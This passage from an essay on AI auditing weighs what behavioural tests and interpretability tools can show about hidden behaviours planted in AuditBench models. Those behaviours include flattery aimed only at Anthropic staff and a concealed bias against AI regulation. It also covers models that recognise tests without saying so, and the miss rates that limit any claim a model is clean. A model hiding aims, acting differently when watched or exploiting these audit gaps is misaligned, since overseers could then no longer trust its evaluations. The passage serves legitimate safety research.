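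This case shows convincingly that behavioural testing is limited, since a test can't reveal behaviour that it doesn't trigger. Internal tools may not reveal that behaviour either. A tool that reads activations needs the model to process some input, and if no input contains the trigger, there may be nothing suspicious in the activations. Such a tool therefore also depends on the coverage premise, unless the model represents its hidden aim even when it isn't acting on it. Proofs based on the weights avoid this problem, but only for very small networks.

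For one of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, which is the kind of failure that motivates looking inside a model, but none of the internal tools helped. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, worked in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

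### Internal evidence in developers' documents

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues describe how the company used interpretability tools in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The company applied the tools to questions whose answers nobody could check independently, such as whether a model had recognised a test without saying so, or was reasoning about how a grader would score it. Most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

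These uses bear mainly on the consistency premise of a behavioural argument. If a model detects tests without its output showing this, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Nanda's talk draws on Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. A developer could use it to weaken the model's representation of being tested, then repeat the test. If the model behaved worse, she would have reason to doubt her earlier results. Unchanged behaviour would give the consistency premise some support, as long as the steering had stopped the model from detecting the test. She wouldn't need a complete description of the mechanism to do this.

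Researchers also use tools that read a model's internals to suggest why it misbehaved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reported four case studies using a tool they built to describe activations in words. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may have helped researchers choose between plausible guesses, but the cases don't show that it found anything they couldn't have guessed from the behaviour.

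People outside the company that developed a model may be unable to check evidence about its internals. In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues noted that external auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. If a safety argument relied on internals, regulators and customers would then have to trust the developer's own analysis.

### Finding a problem and certifying that none exists

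An internal tool doesn't have to be reliable to help an auditor find a problem, because the auditor can check what it suggests. Some of the *AuditBench* models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. On one of them, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder. It saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and confirmed the bias from the answers. This would work even if none of the three premises about the mechanism were true. The agent didn't need access to internals to find the bias, since prefilling with varied prompts succeeded in 15 runs.

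A tool can also help identify the facts a model uses without making its decisions much easier to predict. On *Pando* models that gave no explanation, the best gradient-based tool raised the predictor's F1 score for naming the facts behind a decision, which penalises both wrong and missing facts, from 61.6% to 78.4%. The predictor's accuracy on the decisions themselves rose by less than five percentage points. Knowing that a model uses a risk rating is enough to start an investigation, but predicting its decisions also requires knowing the rating at which they change.

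To certify that a model has no hidden problem, a developer needs to know how often her audit would miss one. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour, and that her audit never raises a false alarm. If p is that initial chance and m is the share of hidden behaviours the audit misses, then after an audit that finds nothing,

chance of a hidden behaviour = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

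The best *AuditBench* tool missed 42% of the time, so an audit that found nothing would reduce the chance of a hidden problem from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest models, those trained on chats and then with KTO, the average tool missed 77.8% of the time, which would reduce the chance only to about 8%. Reducing it to 0.1% would require an audit that catches more than 99% of hidden behaviours. These figures hold only if the real problem is about as hard to find as the planted ones.

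Combining methods helps most if they miss different things. Nanda hopes that interpretability will provide this "de-correlated signal". Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of problems and an internal tool misses 60%. If the misses are independent, together they miss 24%, but if the internal tool misses everything the tests miss, together they still miss 40%. *AuditBench* gives some reason to expect overlap on the hardest models, where no tool of any kind raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.
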